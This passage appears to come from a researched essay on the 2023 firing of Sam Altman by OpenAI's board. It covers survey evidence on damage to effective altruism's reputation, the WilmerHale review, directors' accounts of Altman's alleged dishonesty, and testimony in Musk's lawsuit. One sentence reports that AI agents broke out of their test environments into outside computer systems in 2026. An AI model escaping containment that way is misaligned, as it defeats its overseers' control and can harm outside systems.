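On 18 January, bern (2024) posted this part of *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* on the EA Forum. One reader downvoted the post, calling the list "an annoying strawman" of the criticism the movement had faced, and thought it encouraged a bad attitude to critics. The reader was "quite uncertain" about this reaction, claimed only weak evidence for it, and agreed with the essay's general point.

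The objection has some merit, because Alexander attributes the lessons to nobody in particular and some of his pairs do not conflict. Bankman-Fried was facing criminal charges, so his lawyers had good reason to want him quiet, whereas OpenAI's directors had to persuade the staff to accept a decision. A person can follow both pieces of advice by asking who needs an explanation and what the legal risk is. The two lessons about strong boards do contradict each other, and Alexander is right that one failed firing does not settle which is correct.

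His list also leaves out the warnings from Tallinn and Jason, neither of which reverses a lesson from FTX. Jason drew his warning from both events, because in each one people had trusted a founder with a short record and a great deal to gain.

### How much damage it did

No survey shows how much the firing changed opinions of effective altruism. The research group Rethink Priorities has surveyed the movement's members and the American public several times, but none of those surveys separates the effect of the firing from that of FTX's collapse.

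*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) surveyed 398 members of the effective altruism community between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Their average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, down from 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 4% (about a dozen) named the OpenAI board as a very important reason, and 13% named FTX. The firing was only weeks old, while FTX had collapsed a year earlier, so the timing should, if anything, have inflated the figure for OpenAI.

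Moss and colleagues also found that 31% of members had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. The researchers had added the question because members wanted to know how behaviour had changed after FTX, not after Altman's firing. People who had left the movement in disgust were less likely to answer.

Most of the public had not heard of effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimated that 3% of American adults knew what it was, or about 1% on a stricter test, in line with polls from May 2022 to October 2023. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025), which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, again found about 1% on the strict test and between 1% and 2% on the looser one. Of the people who knew of the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. Neither figure had clearly changed since the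 summer of 2024.

Elsey and Moss did check whether the FTX scandal had an effect. Among people who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, and those who had not gave it 5.6. Elsey and Moss made no such comparison for the firing. It would have been hard to design, since 62% of adults had heard of OpenAI, most of them presumably because of ChatGPT.

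These surveys suggest that the firing did not turn the general public against effective altruism, because the public had barely noticed the movement. But Ruby's fear concerned a few thousand people in AI companies and governments. A national survey in which one person in a hundred knows of the movement doesn't measure what OpenAI's engineers or White House officials think of it.

In Washington the label did become an insult. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI risk to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited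 a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on the risks of AI and also wanted its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money can't explain much of the distrust.

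Sacks complained about donors and propaganda, and mentioned Bankman-Fried but not OpenAI's old board. He also opposed regulation of AI and wanted to beat China, so he had reason to attack the movement regardless of what happened at OpenAI. The firing may have made his audience more receptive, as the LessWrong commenter who wrote about "radicalized" technology workers had predicted, but nothing in the attack shows that it did.

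People who worry about AI catastrophe still got important jobs. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The headline calls him a well-known AI doomer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on AI safety and standards for the US government under two administrations.

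Christiano did not tone down his views to get the seat. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that there is a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, possibly very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His career is also evidence against the gloomiest version of Ruby's story, in which officials and AI companies avoid anyone connected with such fears. But he is only one person, and he has an unusual technical reputation. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and people with weaker technical records may have found it harder to get hired.

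His appointment does not rule out lasting harm from the firing, because much else had changed by 2026. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to the company's new structure and to commitments it had made during year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation also said AI had advanced very quickly and that it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Shortly before the appointment, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into outside computer systems, which gave OpenAI a reason to want a prominent safety researcher on its board, whatever it thought of the directors who had fired Altman.

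## Why the board acted and why it lost

OpenAI's directors had considered Christiano for a board seat once before, in 2023, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), which collects extracts from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The directors also considered three other specialists in AI safety, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups and helped to deadlock the board.

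The conflict may have been about safety, or Altman may have been trying to choose the people who could fire him. Much of the evidence that has come out since 2023 fits both explanations. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have each said they voted to fire him mainly because they could not trust what he told them.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024.

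WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, which contradicts the theory of a safety coup. WilmerHale faulted the directors for firing Altman quickly, without warning important people, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. But Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

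The summary's best-known finding is that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This clears him of less than it seems to, because a board can have good reasons to fire a chief executive it is not obliged to fire, and the summary does not state whether Altman had lied.

The people who released the summary had also just decided to keep Altman. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him for the board before and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned how long they had known each other. The company also had a reason to favor the finding about safety, since a dispute over dangerous products would worry customers more than a quarrel among directors. The finding needs support from people with different interests, and the old directors have since provided some.

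### Toner's account

Toner gave her fullest public explanation in May 2024 on the TED AI Show podcast. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. She gave four main examples, and a LessWrong user later checked each against the public evidence.

Her first example was that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman appeared to accept this, but the LessWrong user was not convinced that it was misconduct. OpenAI had expected little from the launch, developers had been able to use the underlying model since March, and nobody had produced a rule that required Altman to tell the board. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, that Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified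 that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern". If she remembers correctly, the directors took the matter seriously long before they needed reasons to fire Altman.

Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In her deposition, she explained that people at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how the fund worked, and that he then emailed the board to find out. Altman testified that he had owned the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Even if that is right, he should have told the directors, because they had counted him as independent.

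Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The LessWrong user thought the charge could be serious but had no details to judge it by. McCauley later confirmed several examples under oath.

The last example concerned the research paper in which Toner had praised Anthropic. She said that after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to press reports, he had told them that McCauley wanted her gone. In 2024 Toner was the only named person saying that Altman had lied about this, and the LessWrong user called the evidence "far from decisive". McCauley has since confirmed under oath that Altman misrepresented her as saying that Toner should leave.

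Toner's claim that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had weaker support. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that he and his colleagues had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI. The LessWrong user considered Toner's claim false and trusted her judgment slightly less because of it.

Another LessWrong writer, who was much harder on Altman, argued that the pattern of incidents could not be explained away, even if any one of them could. The writer thought that lying to directors to change the board's membership was enough by itself to require a firing. After asking for clarification of the podcast, the writer reported that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT and the fund but had not lied about them. On this account, the accusation of lying depends mainly on the safety processes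 and the attempt to remove Toner.

Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's findings and did not dispute any of her examples. Toner and McCauley also wrote in The Economist that month that companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when so much profit is at stake, and they criticised OpenAI for not releasing the full review. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman forthcoming. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, this is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, since he had good reason to be open with a new board at first.

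### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. In 2025, lawyers questioned most of the people involved in the firing, and a jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026.

The most important document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors in 2023. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for it after he raised concerns with them. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear". Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman, and he confirmed at the trial that he had been thinking about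 it for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated, without checking, her account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which she had heard from another executive. He never spoke to several of the people whose experiences he described because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

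McCauley's deposition was more specific. A lawyer read out six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that OpenAI's safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
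- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley's opinion about whether Toner should leave.
- He said that the legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review.

Murati supported the last of these. Altman had told her that the lawyers did not think a review was necessary. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked under oath whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*).

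That is the best evidence for any of the alleged lies, but it comes from one person. Sutskever got the story from Murati, and McCauley said she had seen screenshots of it. Sutskever also admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". On cross-examination, he called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

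None of the witnesses against Altman was entirely disinterested. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were defending their own votes, although Sutskever's roughly $7 billion in OpenAI shares also gave him a reason not to damage the company. Zilis had left the board months before the firing, but she has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her. Murati comes closest to an independent witness. She was never a director and had worked to bring Altman back, so she had little reason to make the old board look good. But she now runs a rival company, and the directors had relied on complaints she supplied.

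Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted the judge as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". But on 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Musk, let alone whether he had misled his directors in 2023.

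### Whether distrust and safety can be separated

Four of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety. The directors said that Altman had given false information about whether anyone needed to check GPT-4 Turbo's safety, not that the model was dangerous. Their complaint therefore seems consistent with WilmerHale's finding and with Toner's own statement that the firing was not about slowing OpenAI down. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, made the same distinction, saying that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

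McCauley also connected oversight to what she expected from AI, testifying that people increasingly doubted whether the board was really overseeing the company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Her beliefs about AI may well have made her less willing to give Altman another chance, since somebody who expects AI to become very dangerous has more reason to insist on an honest chief executive.

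During the weekend of the firing, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She was summarizing other people's views in the middle of a crisis. If her summary is accurate, the directors objected to Altman controlling AGI, which is different from objecting to OpenAI building it. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

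Sutskever's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a plot by effective altruists. He thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave the board, but within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures in 2023 gave him that majority.

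Distrust of Altman fits the evidence much better than a wish to slow AI down. No witness described a decision to delay a product or stop a training run, and the directors' main complaints would have troubled people with no fear of AI.

### The talks with Anthropic

A day or two after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Critics of the old board could see this as the real purpose of the firing. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and Toner had just praised Anthropic in print. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy and about its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

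Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger with Anthropic. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but he could not say whether anyone had argued for it. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had initiated contact. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Toner disputed this account after the deposition became public. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory that the others were supportive. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that, in testimony the jury heard, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". She may have been willing to consider a merger without favouring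 one, and Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have taken that for support.

The timing suggests that the directors improvised the merger talks. If they had planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have raised the practical obstacles before firing Altman, and they would not have begun by giving his job to Murati. But the talks show how differently the directors and the staff saw the company. A merger could have served OpenAI's mission, while most employees would have seen it as a takeover by a competitor.

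### Why the firing did not last

The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plans because they expected Altman to fight. Toner said on the podcast that once he had "any inkling" of the plans, he would do everything he could to undermine the board. She was probably right about Altman, but secrecy stopped the directors from testing their evidence and finding allies.

Toner testified that the directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, look at either man's personnel file, or consult Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever's memo had suggested that they speak to certain people, including the senior researcher Bob McGrew, but Sutskever knew of no discussion about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to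 WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

This supports a milder version of the lesson about proof. Decisive evidence of a pattern of dishonesty may never exist, because each incident has an innocent explanation, and a board that waits for it may never act. But the directors had weeks to ask a few witnesses for statements they would stand behind, and instead they used a memo whose author had not checked its main claims.

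The board members then failed to explain themselves. Altman testified that they would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, said that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city". Fear of a leak cannot justify their failure to explain, because by then there was nothing left to leak.

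Murati's case shows that an explanation might not have been enough. Early on the Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She had supplied some of those reasons herself, but she still wanted him back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The advice to speak early still holds, but the directors also needed someone the staff trusted to confirm that the complaints were true.

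The directors had expected Murati to do this. They made her interim chief executive, but according to Toner she did not want to stay in the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her own conversations with the directors had mattered. Field reported that Toner said Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism may be fair, but the directors should have asked Murati what she would say in public before they depended on her. This is the best evidence for the lesson about corporate politics, and following it would not have required them to be devious.

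Sutskever had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to "feel strongly either way". Toner mentioned several reasons they had to want Altman back: loyalty to colleagues, belief in the work, fear that Altman would retaliate against critics, and the money many employees were about to make from the share sale. She also said people inside the company presented the choice as Altman's return or OpenAI's destruction. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

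The directors had been discussing the firing for weeks, so they could have considered waiting until the employees' share sale was over. That would have removed one reason for employees to revolt, but it would also have increased the risk of a leak.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more credible. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, calculated during the crisis that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Employees who left could hope to keep their colleagues and much of their money, and the directors would have been left with a company that had few employees. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own shares. He changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

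Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman returned and had vetoed at least two, although he described their input as suggestions. The episode strongly supports Tallinn's warning about voluntary governance. The old board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court took it away. But OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the company's founding documents gave the directors no control over either.
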